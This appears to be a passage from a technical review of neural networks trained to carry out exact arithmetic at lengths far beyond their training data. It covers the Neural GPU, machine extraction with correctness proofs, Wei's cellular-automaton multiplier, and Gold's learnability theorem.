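The Neural GPU's failures are a reason not to trust a large ratio of test length to training length, and Papazov and colleagues designed their tests with those failures in mind. Besides ten random pairs, they tested every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit. All nine binary-addition models passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but four failed on the repeated digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps, and a successful model had to get every one right. Even so, these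 tests never require a carry to travel through a long run of 9s. If the repeated digits add up to 9, no carry ever starts, and if they add up to 10 or more, every column produces its own carry.

### Extracting a machine and proving it correct

The 2025 paper relied on such tests. The 2026 paper adds a way to turn the trained network into an ordinary machine with few states. The software runs the network on random problems, collects its vectors $h$, and makes each group of vectors that lie close together into one state. It then merges states until each combination of state and symbol leads to a single next state. If it reaches a contradiction, it starts again with a stricter definition of "close". In one example, the extracted machine stopped changing after 23 problems.

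Another version of the network makes the machine easier to extract, because its matrices contain probabilities. Further training pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, and choosing the most probable option in each case then gives the machine.

The extracted machine is small enough to reason about. Each proof matches its states to stages of the expert's calculation, then shows that the match holds at the start and that every possible step produces the same action in both machines and preserves the match. By induction, they agree for as long as the calculation lasts. GPT-6 Astra wrote eight such proofs, which Papazov and colleagues checked, partly with software. The proofs for addition and multiplication, in binary and decimal, cover operands of every length, including operands of unequal length and operands with leading zeros.

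These proofs are about the extracted machine. Applying them to the network itself requires an assumption. For the first kind of extraction, it is that no further problem would ever change the extracted machine. For the second, it is that the network's state never drifts too far from the intended one. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest drift, $\rho$ the largest rounding error in a score, and $\mu$ the smallest lead of a correct action over its rivals, then the network always acts correctly when

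$$\mu>\varepsilon+2\rho$$

The experiments support these assumptions but can't prove them for calculations of unlimited length. Anyone who needs certainty can use the extracted machine instead of the network.

The larger probability-based networks had enough capacity to represent the faulty machines that stop too early, and the training data could not have ruled those machines out. Yet in five of six configurations for each binary task, the networks passed all the tests at the longest length. Training evidently favoured the general rule, but nobody has yet explained why.

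### A multiplication rule that fits in 321 parameters

The network that Wei built for binary multiplication is much smaller. It is a cellular automaton, which means that every cell in its grid of bit products repeatedly updates itself from its own value and those of its neighbours. In the first column, where the products collect, a cell with value $v$ follows the rule

$$\text{remainder}=v \bmod 2,\qquad \text{carry}=\left\lfloor v/2\right\rfloor$$

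The remainder stays, the carry moves to the next cell, and new products arrive from the side. For two $n$-bit numbers, the column contains the answer after about $n+2$ updates.

The network learned this rule from single updates. For each example, Wei took numbers of 2 to 6 bits, ran the correct rule for a random number of steps, and trained the network to predict the next grid. Each cell's input also indicates whether its value is odd or even, which makes the remainder easy to compute. After every update, the software rounds all the values to whole numbers so that small errors don't build up. The network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error, which gives an extension ratio of 683.

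Rounding may be an important part of this. The adders in *NCPU*, which are also networks of cells on a grid, were trained with 64 to 128 updates and were almost always right within that span. When the researchers let four of them run longer, three reached the right sums but didn't hold them, and by update 256 between 2% and 69% of their answers were still correct. Wei's network, by contrast, runs until the grid stops changing.

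Wei tested only random pairs of numbers, which leaves the same doubt about rare cases as the early Neural GPU results. The design would allow a stronger check, which is to run the network on every possible neighbourhood. There are fewer than 10,000 of these, including those at the edges, because cells in the first column never exceed 3 and all the others contain 0 or 1. If the network never broke the rule on any of them, its answers would be right at every length, apart from any differences in numerical rounding between grids of different sizes. Mohsenvand used the same kind of argument to certify Sketchpad from its 1,553 views.

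### What each design supplies

The strongest results come from systems that receive a great deal in advance.

| System | Supplied in advance | Left for the network to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | running totals; labels for columns and operands | adding two digits with a carry; finding the labelled digits; stopping |
| Papazov and colleagues | every read, write and move of a correct method; unlimited external memory | what to remember between steps, and how to act on it |
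| Wei | all products of two bits; an odd-or-even signal; rounding; the correct result of every update | one local rule for moving and carrying |
| Mohsenvand | the layout, the order of steps and the storage of results | the digit, carry and next operation for each view |

In 1967, Gold proved that no learner can identify every computable function from problems and answers alone, even with unlimited examples. Training on intermediate steps, recorded from an expert's actions, avoids this limit. Gold's theorem concerns all computable functions together, so it doesn't rule out a network learning addition from sums and their answers. The Neural GPU came close to learning addition this way, but no one proved that any of its models was correct at every length.
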